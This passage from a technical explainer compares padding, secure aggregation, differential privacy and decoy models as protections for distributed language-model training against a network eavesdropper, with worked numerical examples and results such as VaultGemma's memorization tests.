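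| Sending method | Total sent per 30 minutes | Time to send the update |
|---|---|---|
| One burst at 5 gigabits per second | 200 GB | 5 minutes |
| Constant 5 gigabits per second | 1,125 GB | 5 minutes |
| Constant 1 gigabit per second | 225 GB | 27 minutes |

At the higher constant rate, more than four fifths of the traffic is dummy data. The lower rate adds only 12.5 percent, but the sites would spend most of the half hour waiting unless they trained during the transfer, as they do in Streaming DiLoCo. On a leased fiber, the dummy data may cost nothing extra because the developer has already paid for the full capacity. The developer would also have to keep the tunnel running at the same rate before and after training, or the eavesdropper could still see when the run started and ended.

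## What do secure aggregation and differential privacy protect?

Secure aggregation hides each site's update but reveals the sum, and differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single training example. Neither stops an eavesdropper who can read the sum from copying the model. Researchers developed secure aggregation for federated learning, where participants may not trust each other or the server, but a company that owns all its sites mainly has to worry about outsiders.

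### Masks that cancel out

In secure aggregation, each pair of sites agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One site adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own. Suppose sites A, B and C have updates of 5, 2 and 8. A and B share the mask 4, A and C share 7, and B and C share 1.

| Site | Update | Masks | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 4 + 7 | 16 |
| B | 2 | − 4 + 1 | −1 |
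| C | 8 | − 7 − 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 15 | 0 | 15 |

With secure aggregation, the messages look nothing like the updates, but they have the same sum. According to *The Privacy Concern*, by TU Berlin's CommIT group, secure aggregation is the most common privacy baseline in production federated learning.

A real update contains billions of numbers, and each needs its own masks. Each pair of sites can agree on a short secret seed and generate the same random masks from it, so they don't have to send the masks to each other. A public-key exchange lets them agree on the seed secretly even if someone reads every message between them.

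An eavesdropper who collects all three messages can still add them to get 15. In a ring all-reduce, the partial sums stay masked until the last site has added its part, but the finished chunks then travel around the ring unmasked. With one tap on a four-site ring, she still gets three quarters of the average, though she can no longer read the one message that contains only one site's data.

### When a site drops out

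If C fails before sending its message, the masks it shared with A and B don't cancel. The messages from A and B add up to 15, but their updates add up to 7. The other 8 comes from those masks.

In case a site drops out, each site splits its secret into shares before the round and gives one to every other site. A single share is useless, but enough of them together reveal the secret. If C disappears, A and B combine their shares of C's secret, work out C's masks and subtract them.

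This creates a new risk. If C's message is only late, anyone who knows C's masks could add 8 to its message of 0 and learn its update. Each site therefore adds a second, private mask and splits that mask into shares too. The other sites reveal C's private mask if its message arrived and its paired masks if it didn't, but never both.

Data centers should drop out less often than phones do, but secure aggregation would still work poorly with Decoupled DiLoCo. Its synchronizer often needed a report from only one learner before it went ahead, and if only one reported, the "sum" would be that learner's own update. The developer would have to require a higher minimum number of learners, which would make them wait for each other more often.

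### Whole numbers and compressed updates

Computers normally store updates as floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. Adding a large mask to a small update would round off some of the update's digits, so the masks wouldn't cancel exactly. But small masks reveal too much. If every mask were between 0 and 9, anyone who saw A's message of 16 would know that A's update was between −2 and 16.

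The sites therefore round their values to whole numbers and use arithmetic that wraps around to zero at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. If the limit is 100, B's message of −1 becomes 99. The messages now add up to 115, which wraps around to 15. With masks chosen at random from 0 to 99, each message is equally likely to be any number in that range, whatever the update.

The limit has to be higher than the largest possible sum, which makes the messages longer. If eight sites each send a value from 0 to 15, the sum can reach 120, so each value takes 7 bits instead of 4. Values that start at 16 bits grow to 19, a much smaller proportional increase.

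The 4-bit format in Streaming DiLoCo is harder to mask because its values are powers of two instead of evenly spaced. If the possible sizes are 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, the sum over eight sites can range from −512 to 512, which takes 11 bits to represent. With formats that give each block of values its own scale, the sites would also have to agree on a common scale first, because they can't add numbers in different units.

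Sparse updates are also hard to combine with masks. In SparseLoCo, each site chooses which 32 of every 4,096 values to send, but a mask cancels only if both sites in a pair use it at the same position. Masking all 4,096 positions would undo the compression. The sites could instead agree on random positions, but then they would no longer send the largest values. PowerSGD, the low-rank method, is easier to combine with masks because each site multiplies its update by a thin matrix that all the sites already have, and the sites need only the sum of the results.

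Some training systems also depend on seeing each update separately. In the Covenant-72B run, a validator scored individual uploads, and participants rescaled them relative to their median size. Neither step would have been possible with only the sum of the updates.

### What the sum still reveals

The shared model depends only on the averaged update, so an eavesdropper who has the sum can update her copy exactly as she could without secure aggregation. She loses access only to each site's private model from before the exchange.

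Secure aggregation protects the training data better, because it forces the attacker to attack all the sites' data at once. In the earlier example of eight sites fine-tuning on 4,096 tokens each, DAGER could in principle recover each site's text from that site's gradient, but not from the sum. Other attacks need only the sum. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 100 of 128 short texts from an averaged gradient, which secure aggregation would not have prevented.

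Masks also don't stop one of two sites from subtracting its own update from the sum to get the other's. With more sites, all but one can work together to do the same. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, describe how a dishonest server could do this by filling a round with fake participants that send only zeros. They point out that Google researchers once put 189 fake devices into the training system for the company's phone keyboard. Fake participants are mainly a concern in runs that anyone can join.

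A dishonest server can also attack the sum directly. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2023) presents SEER, an attack that recovers images from batches of up to 512 despite secure aggregation. The server trains the shared model together with a secret decoder, which learns to ignore every image except those with a chosen property, such as being the darkest in the batch. When exactly one image fits, the decoder reconstructs it. The server can isolate a single image more than 90 percent of the time in a large batch from one participant, but with secure aggregation this rate falls towards 37 percent as the batch grows.

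Like MineGrad, SEER needs a dishonest server that sends out specially prepared weights, so a passive eavesdropper can't use it.

### How differential privacy works

Secure aggregation hides the individual inputs to a sum, while differential privacy limits what the result can reveal. The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, in *Protecting trained models in privacy preserving federated learning* (2024), calls differential privacy the strongest known way to limit what results reveal.

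*Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) gives the standard definition. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in one example. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outcomes S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the main limit fails. If ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so an outcome that had a 1 percent chance without a particular text has at most about a 7.4 percent chance with it. An attacker who began with even odds that the text was in the data could become at most 88 percent sure. If ε is 100, e^ε is a number with 44 digits, so the guarantee gives almost no protection.

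Developers usually achieve this with DP-SGD, which changes how each gradient is computed. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) describes the steps:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each example.
2. Clip it, which means shortening it to a maximum length C if it is longer.
3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add random noise to every number in the sum, with standard deviation σC.
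5. Divide by the batch size.

Suppose C = 1 and two examples have gradients of (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4). The first has length 5, so clipping shortens it to (0.6, 0.8). The second has length 0.5 and stays as it is. The sum is (0.9, 1.2). If the noise is (0.5, −0.3), the noisy sum is (1.4, 0.9) and the average is (0.7, 0.45). Adding or removing any example, however unusual, changes the sum by a vector of length at most 1, and the noise partly hides that change.

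The usual analysis of differential privacy assumes that the attacker sees every noisy gradient in the run, so the guarantee covers an eavesdropper who records them all. It also covers anything the eavesdropper calculates from them, even with attacks not yet invented, which compression does not guarantee.

Clipping gradients without adding noise doesn't reliably protect training data. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) measured how often an attacker could extract text that had appeared several times in the fine-tuning data. In one model, clipping reduced the extraction rate for text repeated five times from 46.9 to 5.1 percent. But in Gemma 3, it raised the rate for text repeated 50 times from 61.7 to 83.3 percent. Adding noise reduced memorization more consistently, but also made the models worse at their tasks.

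### Where to add the noise

The noise protects only the messages that already contain it. Boenisch and colleagues distinguish three arrangements, which would affect an eavesdropper on a link between a site and a hub as follows.

| Who adds the noise | What she sees on the way to the hub |
|---|---|
| The hub, after adding up the updates | The site's update with no noise |
| Each site, enough to protect its own update | A fully protected update |
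| Each site, a share of the total | An update with too little noise, unless secure aggregation hides it |

Full noise at every site makes the sum much noisier and the model worse. The third arrangement avoids this. If eight sites each add noise with a standard deviation of 0.35σC, the total has a standard deviation of about σC. Secure aggregation then prevents anyone from seeing an individual update, which has only its own share of the noise.

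### An example, a document or a whole site

A privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one example. VaultGemma, a Google model with one billion weights, has a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), a long document can span several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. The guarantee applies to each sequence separately, even if two are identical.

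The protection weakens quickly for groups of sequences because their ε values add up. A document that fills two sequences has an ε of 4, which allows a factor of 55. Seven copies of one sequence have an ε of 14, which allows a factor of 1.2 million. These factors are upper limits, and the actual leak may be much smaller.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested this weakness in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*. Google had found no memorized text in about one million random samples. Diwan and colleagues instead chose 14,460 passages that each appeared at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. They gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each passage, and it reproduced the next 50 exactly in 7.6 percent of cases. Gemma 2 with two billion weights, which has no privacy guarantee, did so in 10.9 percent. The result is consistent with VaultGemma's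 privacy guarantee, which offers no strong protection for text that appears many times.

A developer could also try to hide everything that one site contributed. In private federated learning, each participant trains locally and then clips its whole update, as in *DP-LAC* (2026), a method for fine-tuning language models. The noise needed to hide one participant's update is small compared with the combined update from thousands of phones, but not compared with that from a few data centers.

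VaultGemma's noise setting, σ = 0.614, would add far too much noise for normal training if only eight site updates were summed. Over one billion weights, the noise vector would be about 19,400C long, where C is the maximum length of a clipped gradient or update. VaultGemma summed about 518,000 clipped gradients per step, so the sum could be up to 518,000C long. Eight clipped site updates add up to at most 8C, and the noise would be about 2,400 times that length, though much of it would fall in directions that hardly affect the model.

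### Why noise doesn't protect the weights

In the worked example, every site uses the noisy average, (0.7, 0.45), as the gradient for its next step. *Prime Collective Communications Library* (2025), a report on software for training across the internet, notes that all participants apply exactly the same step to stay in sync. An eavesdropper who reads the noisy average can apply it too, and her copy of the model will match theirs. As with compression, she has to leave the distortion in, because no site has a noise-free version.

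Sending whole models is even worse. In Maity and Chakrabarti's comparison, an eavesdropper got a better copy from whole models with noise added (ε = 100) than from weight differences without noise.

### Private pretraining so far

When Google published VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest openly released language model pretrained with differential privacy, and no larger one appears to have followed.

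Private training needs very large batches because the noise doesn't grow with the batch. VaultGemma's batches contained about 530 million tokens, compared with one to ten million in ordinary training. Over 100,000 steps, that comes to about 53 trillion tokens. According to Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement, the noise also makes training less stable and more expensive. The developers used earlier experiments from *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (Mckenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) to help choose the settings.

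Some of the protection comes from choosing each batch at random. A sequence had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of appearing in any batch, and the guarantee depends on the attacker not knowing which sequences were chosen. If sites sent each other lists of the chosen sequences over a readable link, the guarantee would not hold against anyone who read them.

The table compares VaultGemma's scores with those of two models trained without differential privacy.

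| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The VaultGemma team says the model performs about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. Privacy accounts for only part of the gap to Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the older architecture and data mixture of Gemma 2.

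Models trained with differential privacy may also state more false facts. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) checked individual claims in encyclopedia articles written by models. VaultGemma's articles were less accurate than those of the Gemma models trained without differential privacy. The paper also tested GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, by fine-tuning it on articles about recent AI products. Accuracy rose from 32.9 to 37.7 percent without differential privacy, but only to 33.8 percent with ε = 16. With ε = 8, accuracy fell to 31.6 percent, so the model had apparently learned none of the new facts.

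Google now also promotes private fine-tuning. In a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented the software behind VaultGemma as a way for companies to protect their own fine-tuning data. Private fine-tuning requires much less computation than private pretraining, but the VaultGemma team warns that it does not protect the pretraining data.

### Private versions of DiLoCo

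No one appears to have published a differentially private version of DiLoCo. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) describes DiLoCo as a form of FedOpt, a general method for federated learning, so the technique used to make federated learning differentially private applies in principle. But that technique clips each site's whole update and adds noise, and averaging over only a few sites leaves too much of that noise in the result.

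It would be more practical for each site to use DP-SGD in its local steps. Its pseudo-gradient would then be private before it left the site, even without secure aggregation, but the average update would be noisier. If eight sites each process an eighth of a batch and add their own noise, the noise in the average update is √8, or about 2.8, times as large as if they had added noise once to their combined gradient.

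The developer might do better to keep the combined gradient and exchange it at every step. With batches as large as VaultGemma's, the sites would exchange one gradient for every 530 million tokens. With DiLoCo, if each site takes 500 local steps of 4 million tokens, the sites exchange an update after each has processed 2 billion. Sites already communicate rarely in private training, so DiLoCo would help less.

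*DPDL* (2026) deals with a different kind of distributed training, where participants exchange gradients directly with their neighbors. Each participant clips its gradients and adds noise before sending them, because someone might intercept them and try to recover the training data.

### Misleading the eavesdropper

A developer might also try to hide the weights with decoys. *Controlling Federated Learning for Covertness* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2023) considers a server that sends out models and receives gradients from 20 participants, while an eavesdropper sees the models but not the gradients.

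The server trains a real model and a decoy, and chooses which to send in each round. It tends to send the real one when many participants are available, because those rounds contribute more to training. The eavesdropper can tell the two sequences of models apart but doesn't know which is real, so she picks the one she sees more often. The server therefore sends the decoy in most rounds.

Jain and Krishnamurthy fine-tuned a version of BERT to recognize hate speech, successfully updating the real model 16 times in 45 rounds. On a balanced test, the server's real model reached 81 percent accuracy, while the model the eavesdropper chose reached 52 percent, about the same as guessing. When the server sent the real model first and decoys only afterwards, the eavesdropper's model reached 83 percent.

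She did better when she had some data of her own. With a public data set in which 10 percent of the examples were hate speech, her accuracy was 69 percent, even though the server knew about this data and trained the decoy to do well on it.

This method is unlikely to work for a large language model. An eavesdropper can easily find ordinary text and check which of the two models predicts it better. A decoy that passed this test would itself be a useful language model and expensive to train. She could also keep both models.

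An eavesdropper who could also read the gradients could check which ones the server used. The extra rounds would nearly triple the traffic in a run like the one in the experiment. Jain and Krishnamurthy also assume the server can send the final weights over a more expensive secure channel. A developer with a secure channel fast enough for the whole model could use it throughout training and wouldn't need decoys. *Structured Reinforcement Learning for Incentivized Stochastic Covert Optimization* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2024) later tested the idea on a hate-speech classifier again, so there is still no evidence that it works on larger models.

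### Which protection covers which leak

The table assumes that each protection works as intended and that the developer uses it alone.

| Protection | Weights | Training data | Metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link encryption | Hides them on the link | Hides updates and activations on the link | Usually leaves sizes and times visible |
| Secure aggregation | Hides each site's private model, but not the common one | Hides each site's update, but not the sum | No protection |
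| Differential privacy | No protection | Limits what any attack can learn about one protected unit, such as a sequence | No protection |
| Padding | No protection | No protection | Disguises message sizes, but hides timing only if the sites also send at a constant rate |
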